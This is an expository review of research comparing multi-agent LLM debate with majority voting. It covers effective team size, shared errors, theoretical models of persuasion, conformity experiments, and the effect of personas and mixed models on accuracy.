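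The team of 30 self-correcting agents had more than three times the effective size of the team of 30 debaters but was hardly more accurate, because the added diversity was in its wrong answers. The self-correcting agents got 28.2% of the GSM-Hard problems right and the debaters 26.4%, a difference that could be chance. On the other two tasks the gap was less than a point. When the researchers calculated effective size from the overlap in correctness instead, it had a hard ceiling in every condition on GSM-Hard, at about 1.1 for debate and 1.4 for the controls.

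Both kinds of team did far better on GSM-Hard than a single first answer, which was right only 10.0% of the time. Since agents improved as much without each other's messages, Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the gain to re-evaluation. Re-evaluation may help because the prompt asks for the final answer before the reasoning. An agent therefore commits to an answer before working anything out, and any second attempt gives it a chance to correct itself. In an example from a later paper by the same researchers, a Llama-3.1-8B agent was asked how many logs will heat a house from 12 to 32 degrees at 5 degrees per log. It answered 6 and then calculated, correctly, that 20 / 5 = 4.

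The result is therefore weaker evidence against debate in general. The prompt also cut each message from another agent to 120 tokens, including the answer at the start, which left little room for an argument. The noise control, which used irrelevant messages, closely matched self-correction only on GSM-Hard. On GPQA Diamond, it left the answers noticeably more spread out than self-correction did.

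The agents did respond to each other. In ten-agent debates on GSM-Hard, agents who were wrong moved to a correct majority 79% of the time, while agents who were right gave in to a wrong majority 24% of the time. On MMLU-Hard the figures were 89% and 60%. But an agent who joins a majority that would have won anyway doesn't change the result of the vote, so many agents can correct their answers without making the team more accurate. Choi and colleagues give a mathematical argument for a related limit on what the exchange itself can add.

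### Reading more peers or debating for longer

Why would the correlation stay constant as a debating team grows? Bertalanič and Fortuna answer with a theorem about conformity. Suppose most agents already hold the same answer, and a dissenter reads k other agents in each round. Each message in favor of the common answer converts the dissenter with probability α, independently of the others. The dissenter survives one round with probability close to (1 − α)^k and τ rounds with probability (1 − α)^(kτ). If agreement between two random agents starts at a₀, then after τ rounds it is approximately

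1 − (1 − a₀)(1 − α)^(kτ).

Only the product of k and τ matters, so reading two agents for six rounds should have the same effect as reading four agents for three. With α = 0.1, the twelve messages in either case would raise agreement from 80% to about 94%. Letting agents read fewer peers therefore won't protect diversity if the debate runs proportionally longer. The formula does not include team size, so if every agent reads the same number of messages, thirty agents end up as closely aligned as ten, which produces the hard ceiling.

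The proof assumes that agents who hold the common answer never abandon it and that the common answer never changes. Tests with Qwen2.5-7B support the product rule in some settings. In teams of ten on GSM-Hard, agreement was between 0.66 and 0.69 for both ways of reading twelve messages. With four messages on MMLU-Hard, however, agreement was about 0.97 when agents read all four at once and between 0.86 and 0.89 when they read them over several rounds.

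The MMLU-Hard results also conflict with the theorem in a more basic way. Under the theorem's assumptions, agreement can only rise, but it fell from 97% in the agents' first answers to 94% after a full debate among 30 agents. Some agents must therefore have abandoned the common answer during revision.

The assumption that every message is equally persuasive also looks doubtful. In full debates on GSM-Hard, dissenters adopted the team's initial most common answer 25% of the time with four other agents to read and 41% of the time with 29. If each message had the same independent chance of converting them, a rate of 25% with four agents would imply about 88% with 29. Agents may respond more to the share of peers who disagree with them than to the number, as the masking experiments with growing teams also suggested. The product rule is best treated as an approximation for small numbers of peers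 and several rounds.

### How well the law forecasts

The law could make it possible to judge from a trial with small teams whether a large one is worth running. Bertalanič and Fortuna fitted c and β to teams of two, three and five agents, then forecast the effective size of teams of 7 to 30. The average error was 5.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, 5.8% for Ministral-8B and 11.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. A general power law and an S-shaped logistic curve had errors from about 30% to over 70%, but each has three parameters and was fitted to only three points, which left no data to check its shape.

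A fairer comparison is with the original formula, which uses one constant correlation. Its errors were 8.3%, 6.6% and 14.1% for the same models. Letting the correlation change with team size therefore helps a little overall, mostly on GSM-Hard without debate, where the answers keep spreading out. With debate, the original one-parameter formula does nearly as well.

The paper also reports that the law fits its 44 combinations of model, task and condition with an R² of at least 0.97, and usually above 0.99. R² is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, and a high value is very easy to reach here. The law is fitted to the effective size divided by the number of agents. This ratio is 1 for a single agent and, if the effective size stays between 1 and 2, falls to between 0.03 and 0.07 for thirty agents. Nearly any curve that drops steeply and flattens near zero will account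 for most of that variation.

A fit can have a high R² even when its estimate of effective size is far off. For Llama-3.1-8B's debates on GPQA Diamond, the fit has an R² of 0.992, but its c of 0.55 implies an effective size of 1.77 for 30 agents, 46% above the observed 1.21. This error hardly affects the R² because both values are divided by 30 before the comparison, which shrinks the difference to 0.02. The forecasts are much better evidence for the law than the fit is.

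The test format also guarantees a ceiling on MMLU-Hard and GPQA Diamond. Both tests offer four choices, so the effective size calculated from the spread of answers can never exceed four, even if agents answer at random. Ceilings near 1.2 still show that the agents rarely disagree. Of the three tasks, only GSM-Hard could have produced steady growth in effective size.

### When a small effective size is harmless

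A team that agrees on every question has an effective size of 1 whether its answers are right or wrong, so a low effective size does not imply low accuracy. The version of Qwen3-8B that reasons at length gets 87.2% of MMLU-Hard right on its own, and five debating copies have an effective size of 1.02. Qwen2.5-7B gets about 55.5% right on its own, and five copies have an effective size of 1.12. The better model's copies are less diverse mainly because they usually have the right answer already.

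The number does limit what more copies of a model can contribute. If five agents nearly always give the same answer, a sixth will probably give it too, whether or not it is correct. The unanimous wrong answers in the table above matter most for accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, the debating team agreed on a wrong answer to 48% of the questions, so no way of counting those votes could have recovered the right one.

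The apparent loss in effective size also needs a baseline. Bertalanič and Fortuna state that independent samples have zero correlation by construction, so that thirty of them count as thirty. But they also report that agents' first answers, written before any exchange, agree 97% of the time on MMLU-Hard and 51% on GSM-Hard, and they fit a hard ceiling to the MMLU-Hard answers. The stated zero correlation and these first-answer results can't be about the same quantity.

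Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, a follow-up from September, supply the missing distinction. For any one question, copies that answer separately are independent. If a model answers B 98.5% of the time, one copy's B doesn't make the next copy's B any likelier, but two copies will still agree 97% of the time. Across a whole test, their results are correlated because some questions are easier for the model than others. If p_k is the chance that one copy gets question k right and p̄ is the average of those chances, the correlation between two copies' results is

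r = variance of p_k / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

So r can be high even when agents don't influence each other. It also stays the same however many copies answer, so the effective size of an independent vote has an upper limit. That limit doesn't necessarily limit accuracy. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on half the questions and 90% of the time on the rest. Then r is 0.12 and the effective size can't exceed about 8, but a large enough team will vote correctly on every question because the right answer is always the most likely one.

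Debate itself also adds some correlation. For MMLU-Hard, Bertalanič and Fortuna recalculated the correlation after controlling for how often the agents had answered each question correctly before the exchange. The remaining correlation was 0.74 after debate, 0.33 after self-correction and 0.04 with irrelevant messages. Shared difficulty therefore explains nearly all the correlation when the messages are irrelevant, while reading one another's messages makes debaters succeed and fail together on questions where they would otherwise have differed.

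### The limit of a vote among copies

The copies answer each question independently, so as a team grows, its vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. The vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which that answer is right. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this with 13 open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters and up to 30 agents. They estimated how often each model gives each answer from the 30-agent teams' answers, then used those estimates to predict the vote at every team size on five benchmarks. The predictions were off by 0.48 percentage points on average.

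Adding agents barely improved most of these votes. On GSM8K, going from two agents to thirty raised average accuracy by 0.3 points, and on the other benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.3. The chance that at least one agent had the right answer rose much more, from 38% to 54% on GSM8K. The larger teams produced useful answers that voting failed to select.

Making the model more random didn't help. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM-Hard, raising the temperature (which controls how readily a model picks less likely words) from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the average number of different answers among 30 agents from 3.3 to 13. It also lowered r from 0.92 to 0.75, which raises the effective size. But the vote's accuracy rose only from 10.0% to 11.0%, because almost all the additional answers were wrong.

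Accuracy rose considerably when agents read each other's responses, but team size hardly mattered. On GSM8K, two rounds of revision added 26.5 points in teams of two and 26.6 in teams of thirty. The study has no control in which agents revise alone, and it uses the same answer-first prompt, so much of the gain could again come from agents re-evaluating their own answers.

That prompt limits the findings about voting too. Two of the 13 models reason before answering regardless of the prompt. Going from one agent to thirty improved the vote by 7.2 and 2.8 points for these two, while the other eleven changed by at most one point. Reasoning first lets copies of a model reach an answer by different routes, so their votes provide more evidence. This fits the earlier result for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, where five independent answers beat one by 8.4 points. Current frontier models also reason before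 they answer, so the near-zero gains from the answer-first prompt may not apply to them, although their high accuracy on many benchmarks leaves less room for any gain.

Averaging numerical estimates has a similar limit, because it can't remove an error that every sample shares. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked ten of the models for rough estimates of real quantities and found that errors common to all of a model's samples made up about 87% of the squared error. In one case, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B estimated how far Australia's population would stretch if everyone joined hands. The reference answer is about 46 million meters, but four copies gave between 2.5 and 4 million and the fifth gave 25 million. After reading the other answers, the fifth divided its own correct calculation by ten to match them.

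### Mixing models, and what counts as a different answer

If copies share their errors, the obvious remedy is to use agents that don't. Bertalanič and Fortuna split teams of 30 equally among Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. Compared with the Qwen-only teams, effective size rose from 1.12 to 1.34 on MMLU-Hard, from 1.79 to 2.25 on GSM-Hard and from 1.15 to 1.27 on GPQA Diamond. In the abstract, they describe this as an escape from the hard-ceiling regime, but β stayed at 0 on all three tasks, so effective size still had a ceiling, though a higher one.

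The fitted law overstates the gain from using mixed teams. It puts their ceiling at 1.86, 2.85 and 1.80 effective agents on the three tasks, well above the effective sizes that teams of 30 reached, and its forecasts for mixed teams were off by 27.4% on average. A gain of 0.1 to 0.5 effective agents is a safer estimate.

More independence also doesn't guarantee a better vote. In the follow-up, the best combination of five different models had an effective size of 2.01 and answered 83.2% of the questions correctly, while its strongest member, gpt-oss-20b, got 86.8% alone. The other four models' mistakes were more varied but also more frequent. A higher effective size therefore doesn't show that the differences between models or personas are useful.

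For contested questions, a team's measured effective size depends on what counts as the same answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran a small trial in which Qwen2.5-7B wrote programs for 30 coding problems. They compared the programs by which tests they passed and, separately, by the code itself, ignoring comments and layout. Debating teams of ten had an effective size of 1.1 by test results and 1.9 by code. For self-correcting teams, the figures were 1.2 by test results and 3.7 by code. Agents with nearly the same test results had often written different programs.

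If ten agents all conclude that free will is compatible with determinism, a measure of effective size that compares only conclusions would count them as one agent, whether they had ten different arguments or all repeated the same one. To tell these cases apart, a measure for contested questions would also have to compare the agents' premises and reasoning.

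## What the exchange of arguments adds to a vote

A vote uses only the agents' conclusions. In a debate, agents also read each other's reasons, so one agent with a good argument could change the minds of a team that would have outvoted it. Choi and colleagues give the best-known argument against expecting this exchange to help. In their model of debate, an agent's chance of being right rises after some exchanges and falls after others, but on average it doesn't change.

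### Why debate can leave belief unchanged on average

The argument is based on the martingale, a sequence of random quantities in which the expected next value always equals the current one. A gambler's money in a series of fair bets is an example, because it goes up and down but no bet changes it on average.

In Choi and colleagues' model, an agent has a weight for each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. Reading a message adds 1 to the weight of the answer it supports. Suppose an agent has a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so that it is right with probability 0.6. It then reads a message from a peer who is also right with probability 0.6. If the peer is right, the weights become 4 and 2 and the agent's belief in the right answer rises to 0.667. If the peer is wrong, the weights become 3 and 3 and the belief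 falls to 0.5. The expected belief is

0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6.

The result holds only if the peer is exactly as reliable as the agent. With a peer that is right 80% of the time, the expected belief rises to 0.633, and with one that is right 40% of the time, it falls to 0.567.

The general theorem needs four assumptions.

1. The possible answers form a finite set, and an agent's belief consists only of weights on those answers.
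2. An agent draws its answer at random according to its weights. (Formally, it first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those weights, but this averages out to the same thing.)
3. Each message adds the same amount to the weight of its answer, whatever argument it contains and whoever wrote it.
4. The agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it reads.

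The fourth assumption holds if identical agents all read everyone's answers, including their own. It also holds for an agent that rereads only its own answers. It can fail in a chain or a ring, where agents read different messages and soon have different beliefs as a result.

The third assumption is the most contentious because it ignores the content of arguments, which is supposed to be what debate adds to a vote. In the model, an agent responds the same way to a peer who points out its arithmetic mistake as to one who merely disagrees. The theorem therefore describes agents that treat messages as votes, and whether real agents do so has to be tested.

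The theorem also concerns individual agents, not the final vote, which the exchange can make slightly less accurate. If three agents start with weights of 3 and 2, a vote on their first answers is right 64.8% of the time. After one round in which each agent reads all three answers, each is still right 60% of the time, but the vote is right only 64.2% of the time, because the agents have updated on the same messages and are more often wrong together.

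### Choi and colleagues' experiments

Choi and colleagues compared voting and debate in teams of five copies of one model. Their seven benchmarks cover arithmetic, school word problems, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of everyday reasoning, and judging which of two texts is more helpful and less harmful. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Model calls | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
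|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Vote on first answers | 5 | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Debate, everyone reads everyone, two rounds | 15 | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, everyone reads everyone, five rounds | 30 | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Debate, each agent reads only some others, two rounds | 15 | 73.3 | 69.9 |

Voting scored higher than debate overall, with at most a third as many model calls. With Qwen, its entire lead came from arithmetic and word problems. On the other five benchmarks, voting averaged 69.1%, compared with 70.3% for two rounds of debate in which every agent read all the others' responses. With Llama, voting's lead extended to those five benchmarks, where it was 1.4 points.

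As evidence for the martingale, Choi and colleagues show that the agents' average accuracy is nearly flat from the first round of debate to the fifth. But the first of these measurements comes after the agents have already exchanged answers once. A single Qwen agent got 81.4% of the arithmetic questions right, while the five debaters averaged 54.0% after one round. On the word problems, accuracy fell from 87.1% to 77.4%. The theorem predicts no average change, so these drops contradict it. The martingale may still be a fair approximation elsewhere. When the researchers reran each of three rounds on formal logic five times, average accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points per round.

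They also found that the comparison between voting and debate can depend on how a program extracts the final answer from a response. With Du and colleagues' extraction method, Qwen scored 67.0% on word problems by voting and 75.3% by debate. When the prompt required a fixed answer format, it scored 94.0% by voting and 88.7% by debate. Some of the gain in older debate experiments may therefore have come from agents getting another chance to write their answer in a form the program could read.

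Agents did produce correct answers during the debates. In one experiment, the researchers used the answer key to lock in an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, and average accuracy reached as much as 83.6% on Qwen. In a version without the answer key, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. This raised the accuracy of two-round debate from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below that of the vote. Debate would need a way to recognize correct answers, and the majority is a poor guide when only a minority of agents has the correct answer.

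### When one argument can outweigh several votes

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* by changing how agents read messages. In their model, each question has a correct underlying interpretation, called a latent concept. An agent updates its beliefs according to how likely each message would be under each interpretation, so a strong argument counts for more than a weak one.

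Suppose an agent starts undecided between the right interpretation and a wrong one. It reads one message that is six times as likely under the right interpretation and two that are each twice as likely under the wrong one. The odds for the right interpretation become 6 × ½ × ½ = 1.5, a probability of 60%, although a majority vote among the three messages would choose the wrong one.

Hu and colleagues prove that debate beats a vote on the first answers, given several assumptions. The right interpretation must make both the question and the correct answer more likely than any wrong interpretation does, and no agent may rule out any interpretation from the start. The agents' responses must be independent once the interpretation is fixed. At least one first response must also fit the right interpretation better than it fits any other, so that the debate has a correct starting point.

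These assumptions seem too weak for the conclusion. If the two misleading messages are each four times as likely under the wrong interpretation, the odds in favor of the correct one become 6 × ¼ × ¼ = 0.375, and the agent ends up 73% confident in the wrong interpretation despite the correct seed. The proof would also have to limit how misleading the other messages can be. Independence is also doubtful, because models' errors overlap so much and agents may repeat each other after one round. An agent that treats two repetitions of a bad argument as separate evidence will be too confident in it.

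In their experiments, models mostly judge other models' answers, and the results are mixed. On three benchmarks (BIG-Bench, JudgeBench and LLMBar), debate beat the vote in nine of twelve comparisons. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved from 77.8% to 81.8% on LLMBar, but Llama 3.1 8B fell from 81.8% to 74.0% on BIG-Bench. Most of the gains are within the margins of error.

The two theories differ on whether agents can tell a good argument from a merely plausible one. Choi and colleagues assume that agents ignore the difference, while Hu and colleagues assume that they weigh it correctly.

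Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, try to get the benefit of debate by giving the agents unequal roles. A leader first answers alone, and the process stops if the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer suggest that it was confident. Otherwise, the leader receives input from one agent at a time, first a critic, then a supporter and, if it is still unsure, an expert, but only the leader revises its answer.

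This design breaks the symmetry in Choi and colleagues' fourth assumption, since the leader's belief need not match that of the agent it consults. The martingale theorem therefore no longer applies, and expected accuracy could rise or fall. Yoa and colleagues derive a gain from further assumptions. If the leader is unsure on a share u of questions, a consulted agent supplies a correct seed on a share ρ of those, and a seed raises accuracy by at least δ, the gain is at least u × ρ × δ. With values of 20%, 50% and 10 points, the gain is at least one point. Yoa and colleagues also assume that consultation does no harm when there is no seed, so their assumptions already contain most of the conclusion.

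On 500 competition problems with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the leader design scored 87.2% using about 1,100 tokens per question. A vote among seven samples scored 86.4% with 5,200 tokens, and ordinary debate scored 74.8% with 11,800. The leader design beat voting by four questions, so its lower token use is the clearer benefit. Running it five times and voting on the results used 5,400 tokens and scored 88.0%. None of the three baselines has an unsure leader reconsider alone, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the other agents' messages.

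### Debate on an equal budget

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares methods given the same maximum number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while working toward an answer. A single agent could use all of them. In the debate, two agents shared them, answered separately and criticized each other's answers before an aggregator gave the final answer. In a third method, several agents answered separately and a judge picked one answer. Each question required combining several facts. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The table gives average accuracy across the models and two benchmarks.

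| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Debate | Separate answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Debate is ahead only at 100 tokens, too few for either method to reason usefully. The single agent's lead peaks at three points, then shrinks to less than one, probably because half of a large budget is still enough to finish a line of thought. The third method uses a judge, so the table doesn't compare debate with an independent vote.

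Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception. On MuSiQue, the harder benchmark, its debates beat the single agent by 3 to 5 points at every budget from 500 tokens up. But the debates may have used more thinking, because the budgets are only upper limits and a single Gemini agent tends to stop well short of them. When Tran and Kiela told the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering, debate's lead shrank to between 0 and 3 points.

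They also give a theoretical argument for single agents, based on the data processing inequality. A message written from a text can't contain more information about the answer than the text itself, so an ideal reasoner with the whole text does at least as well as one that sees only the message. By the same logic, an ideal reasoner wouldn't need to write out its own reasoning, which is also produced from the question. But real models benefit from writing out their reasoning because they have limited ability to use the information they already have, and another agent's message could help them for the same reason.

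*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg et al., 2026) found a small advantage for debate over voting. Its main experiments use Llama 3.1 70B, an older model that isn't trained to reason at length, on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. One step-by-step answer scored 64.3%. With up to about twenty times as much compute, the best vote scored 68.7% and the best debate, with four agents and two rounds, scored 70.0%. In a third method, mixture-of-agents, several copies of the model propose answers, further layers of copies combine them, and a last copy writes the final answer. This method scored 71.4%.

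Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so debate's lead of 1.3 points could be due to chance. The researchers also tried many combinations of agents and rounds and reported the best one, which favors methods with more settings to vary.

The paper's measure of compute may also favor debate. It estimates running time instead of counting tokens, and by the paper's formulas and hardware figures, writing a token takes about twelve times as long as reading one. Debating agents read a lot, so debate appears to use much less compute when measured by running time than by total tokens. The choice of measure can therefore change whether a result favors debate or voting.

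Reading other agents' messages hurts most when it leaves an agent less room to reason. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) analyzes agents whose reading and reasoning must fit into the same context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. If the window holds 8,000 tokens and the question and other fixed text take up 500, an agent that reads four 1,000-token messages has 3,500 left for reasoning, while an agent answering alone has 7,500. If more reasoning never lowers accuracy, debate can beat voting under this limit only if the messages raise the accuracy an agent could reach with unlimited reasoning. Debate doesn't have this disadvantage when the window is large enough that it never fills up.

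When debate and voting have equal budgets, most results lie between a small loss and a small gain for debate. *PACE* (2026) reviews several such comparisons. In one, voting matched or beat debate in 93% of settings with equal windows. In another, covering 23 models, debate often tied with voting or trailed it. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports a slight average advantage for debate among open models, with many gains and losses that cancel out.

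### How agents respond to each other's reasons

Small average effects could mean that agents ignore each other, or that good and bad influence cancel out. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated these possibilities using five copies of GPT-4o and 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. On the roughly 1,040 questions where the first answers differed, each agent reconsidered its answer under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing only the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

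| | Answers changed | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Accuracy of the vote, all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | – | 36.9% | 76.2% | 3,500 |
| Reconsidering alone | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.4% | 4,469 |
| Seeing answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.2% | 4,522 |
| Seeing answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.4% | 7,019 |

More than a third of the answers changed without any outside influence. The share was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

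Individual agents were more accurate after reading the others' reasoning than after reconsidering alone, but the team's vote was no more accurate. Compared with reconsidering alone, the full exchange corrected the team's answer on 107 questions, made it wrong on 107 others, and used 57% more tokens. The test covered a single round among copies of one model, so other teams might do better.

The agents influenced each other. Of the answers that agents kept when they reconsidered alone, 29.3% changed to another agent's answer when the agents saw only what the others chose. These switches corrected 349 wrong answers, made 295 correct answers wrong, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 316 cases.

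Hao and colleagues compared how often agents switched from wrong answers to right ones and from right answers to wrong ones, adjusting for how many other agents supported the original answer. When agents saw only answers, they switched from wrong to right 33.1% of the time if a correct answer was available, and from right to wrong 24.4% of the time. When they also saw reasoning, the rates rose to 40.4% and 32.1%. Agents therefore have some ability to recognize correct answers, but seeing reasoning didn't improve it, since good and bad switches became more likely by about the same amount.

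The number of correct peers also matters a great deal. When the researchers controlled how many of an agent's four peers were right, its accuracy was 5.6% with none, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A single correct peer helps, as Hu and colleagues' theory predicts, but usually not enough to overcome three who are wrong. About half of the agents that kept a wrong answer after reconsidering had no correct peer to learn from.

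Bad arguments can also be persuasive. In a further experiment on 500 cases, chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them, the model adopted a wrong answer 64.4% of the time when a peer merely stated it and 87.0% of the time when the peer gave a plausible argument for it. The rates were 23.4% and 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus, and 20.0% and 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Agents respond to the content of messages, contrary to Choi and colleagues' third assumption, but they don't weigh it as reliably as Hu and colleagues' theory requires.

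On opinion questions, newer models rarely change their positions during debate. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, ran debates between two or three agents on 50 political and social questions with fixed answer options. The agents ran on versions of GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Depending on the team, an agent's last choice matched its first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

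The agents' reported agreement changed much more. When instructed to be friendly, they reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies, compared with 9.5% to 19.3% when instructed to be hostile. Frequent agreement or conflict in a transcript may therefore mostly reflect the prompt.

An agent can become less sure of its argument without changing its answer. After the other agent objected, Qwen3.8-27B lowered its rating of its own earlier argument from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, although it kept its answer. Inkling rarely changed its rating. Debate could be useful on a contested question such as free will if it makes an agent qualify its argument without changing sides, but Qian doesn't measure whether the revised positions are better.

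### Debate inside a single chain of thought

Some of the back-and-forth of a debate can also take place within one agent. Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) argues that these texts often resemble a conversation in which different perspectives ask questions, disagree and reconcile. Another language model counted an average of about three perspectives per text from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and 1.4 per text from ordinary models. Conversational features were also more common on harder problems.

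*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) tests whether this conversational style helps. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small model on a number puzzle, rewarding correct, properly formatted answers. The model became more conversational as it improved, although it was not rewarded for this. In another experiment, they first trained copies of the model on worked solutions written as either dialogues or monologues. After 40 steps of further training, the dialogue version solved 38% of the puzzles and the monologue version solved 28%.

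This is good evidence that dialogue helped the model learn faster, but weaker evidence that dialogue makes a finished model reason better, because the dialogue and monologue versions of one of the two small models tested ended up almost equally accurate. The researchers also doubled accuracy on the puzzle by strengthening an internal feature associated with expressions of surprise, but that change could have improved reasoning and produced conversational text separately. Several voices in a text also don't show that the model contains several reasoners, since a single reasoner can write in more than one voice.

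If a model already raises and answers objections in its chain of thought, a second copy will often have little to add. This may be part of the reason why debate gave Tran and Kiela's reasoning models no average advantage once they had enough tokens to think, though their experiments didn't test that explanation. Separate agents do have the advantage of writing their first answers without seeing each other's mistakes, whereas an early mistake in a single chain of thought can influence everything after it. But a vote on those first answers already has this advantage, without any exchange of arguments.

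## Whether personas or different models make agents differ

Debate adds little to a vote when the agents are copies of one model, partly because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Researchers try to make agents less alike mainly by giving each one a persona or by running them on different models. Both methods can produce a livelier transcript, but whether they improve the outcome depends on the kind of difference they create.

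Suppose agents are asked the final price of a $100 coat after a shop raises the price by 20% and then lowers the new price by 20%. The correct answer is $96. If one agent playing a pirate and another playing an accountant both answer $100, they differ only in wording. Two agents differ in reasoning method if one multiplies 100 by 1.2 and then by 0.8, while the other adds $20 and then subtracts a fifth of $120. They differ in their errors if they tend to get different questions wrong. On contested questions, agents can also differ in stated opinion, as when one argues for free will and another against it.

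When questions have an answer key, voting improves accuracy only if agents make different errors. Using different reasoning methods can lead to different errors, and in a debate it also lets agents check each other's results by another method. Differences in stated opinion don't help with these questions, such as finding the price of a coat. On a contested question, they can introduce a position that the group would otherwise miss, as long as the agent can give reasons for it. Differences in wording alone don't help with either kind of question.

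### Fifty personas and 23 small models

*Beyond Symmetric Agents*, from September 2026, tests whether debate works because of diversity. It covers 23 open models, all but one with 35 billion parameters or fewer. Each model answered 100 sums, 100 school word problems from GSM8K, 100 academic multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 100 everyday-reasoning questions from CommonsenseQA. Each model also wrote biographies of 40 computer scientists.

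The researchers wrote 50 deliberately odd personas, including a pirate captain, a Soviet-era bureaucrat and a Zen master who speaks in riddles. For each model, they searched all 19,600 possible trios for the most diverse one. They gave the model each persona's one-sentence description and averaged its internal activations into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the description. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the three similarities in a trio are a, b and c, its diversity score is the determinant of the table of similarities:

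D = 1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c².

D ranges from 0 for three identical personas to 1 for three whose vectors are at right angles. A trio scores 0.028 if its pairwise similarities are all 0.9, and 0.784 if they are all 0.3. D is the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are the three vectors, so it is also close to 0 if one persona's vector is nearly a combination of the other two. Each model's agents received the trio with the highest score.

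Each debate had three agents and two rounds of revision, for a total of nine responses, and the vote also used nine. The table gives average percentages across the 23 models. For biographies, the score is the share of checkable claims that a panel of other language models judged correct. Biographies can't be put to a vote, so the researchers pooled the claims from nine separate biographies.

| Task | Single agent | Debate with personas | Plain debate | Nine separate answers |
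|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 90.0 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 75.2 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 73.9 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Biographies | 54.6 | 51.8 | 55.6 | 64.6 |

Plain debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. The vote did about as well as debate on GSM8K and MMLU, and 2.3 points better on CommonsenseQA. Debating agents wrote about as many tokens as voting agents, but the extra reading meant that debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long. The nine-point gap on biographies may be partly due to the pooling, because one bad draft matters less among nine texts than among the three that a debate produces.

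Debates with personas did worse than plain debates on every task. On GSM8K, plain debate beat a single agent by 3.3 points, but debate with personas beat it by only 0.6. On CommonsenseQA, personas lowered scores by an average of 4.4 points. The average drop would be 3.1 points without Ministral-3-8B, which fell from 72% to 39%.

These figures correct for a problem with five models that reason at length. Debate transcripts filled the context window and agents returned empty answers, which the scoring program counted as wrong. On one set of hard science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 24% with a window of about 16,000 tokens and 82% with about 131,000. Debate trailed the vote by 1.8 points on average before the researchers reran the affected debates, and the gap was less than 0.1 points afterwards. Other studies of reasoning models may understate how well debate works if they didn't check for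 empty answers.

The researchers tested eleven trios of personas per model, from least to most diverse, to find out whether diversity itself caused the persona debates' losses. The least diverse trios did worst, scoring 4.3 points below plain debate on GSM8K, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA. With more diverse trios, accuracy stayed flat or rose slightly. The researchers conclude that small models are subject to a "persona tax", because playing any character uses capacity that the model needs for the question. Stronger models lost less, which fits this explanation. But the effects of individual personas varied by 21 points, so the least diverse trios may have done badly because of their particular personas rather than their lack of diversity.

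More diverse trios also disagreed no more than the others in their first answers. A vote needs agents whose answers differ, but the determinant measures how differently a model represents the descriptions, and that difference did not carry over to the answers.

More conventional roles on a stronger model can have some effect on errors. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had three GPT-5.5 Chat agents judge whether a text supports a claim. A skeptic looked for contradictions and gaps, an advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and a domain expert checked details such as names and quantities. Across six benchmarks, the correlation between the advocate's errors and the expert's was 0.86, so the expert added very little. The skeptic's errors correlated less strongly with the advocate's (0.52) and the expert's (0.65). The three agents together had an effective team size of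 about 1.3.

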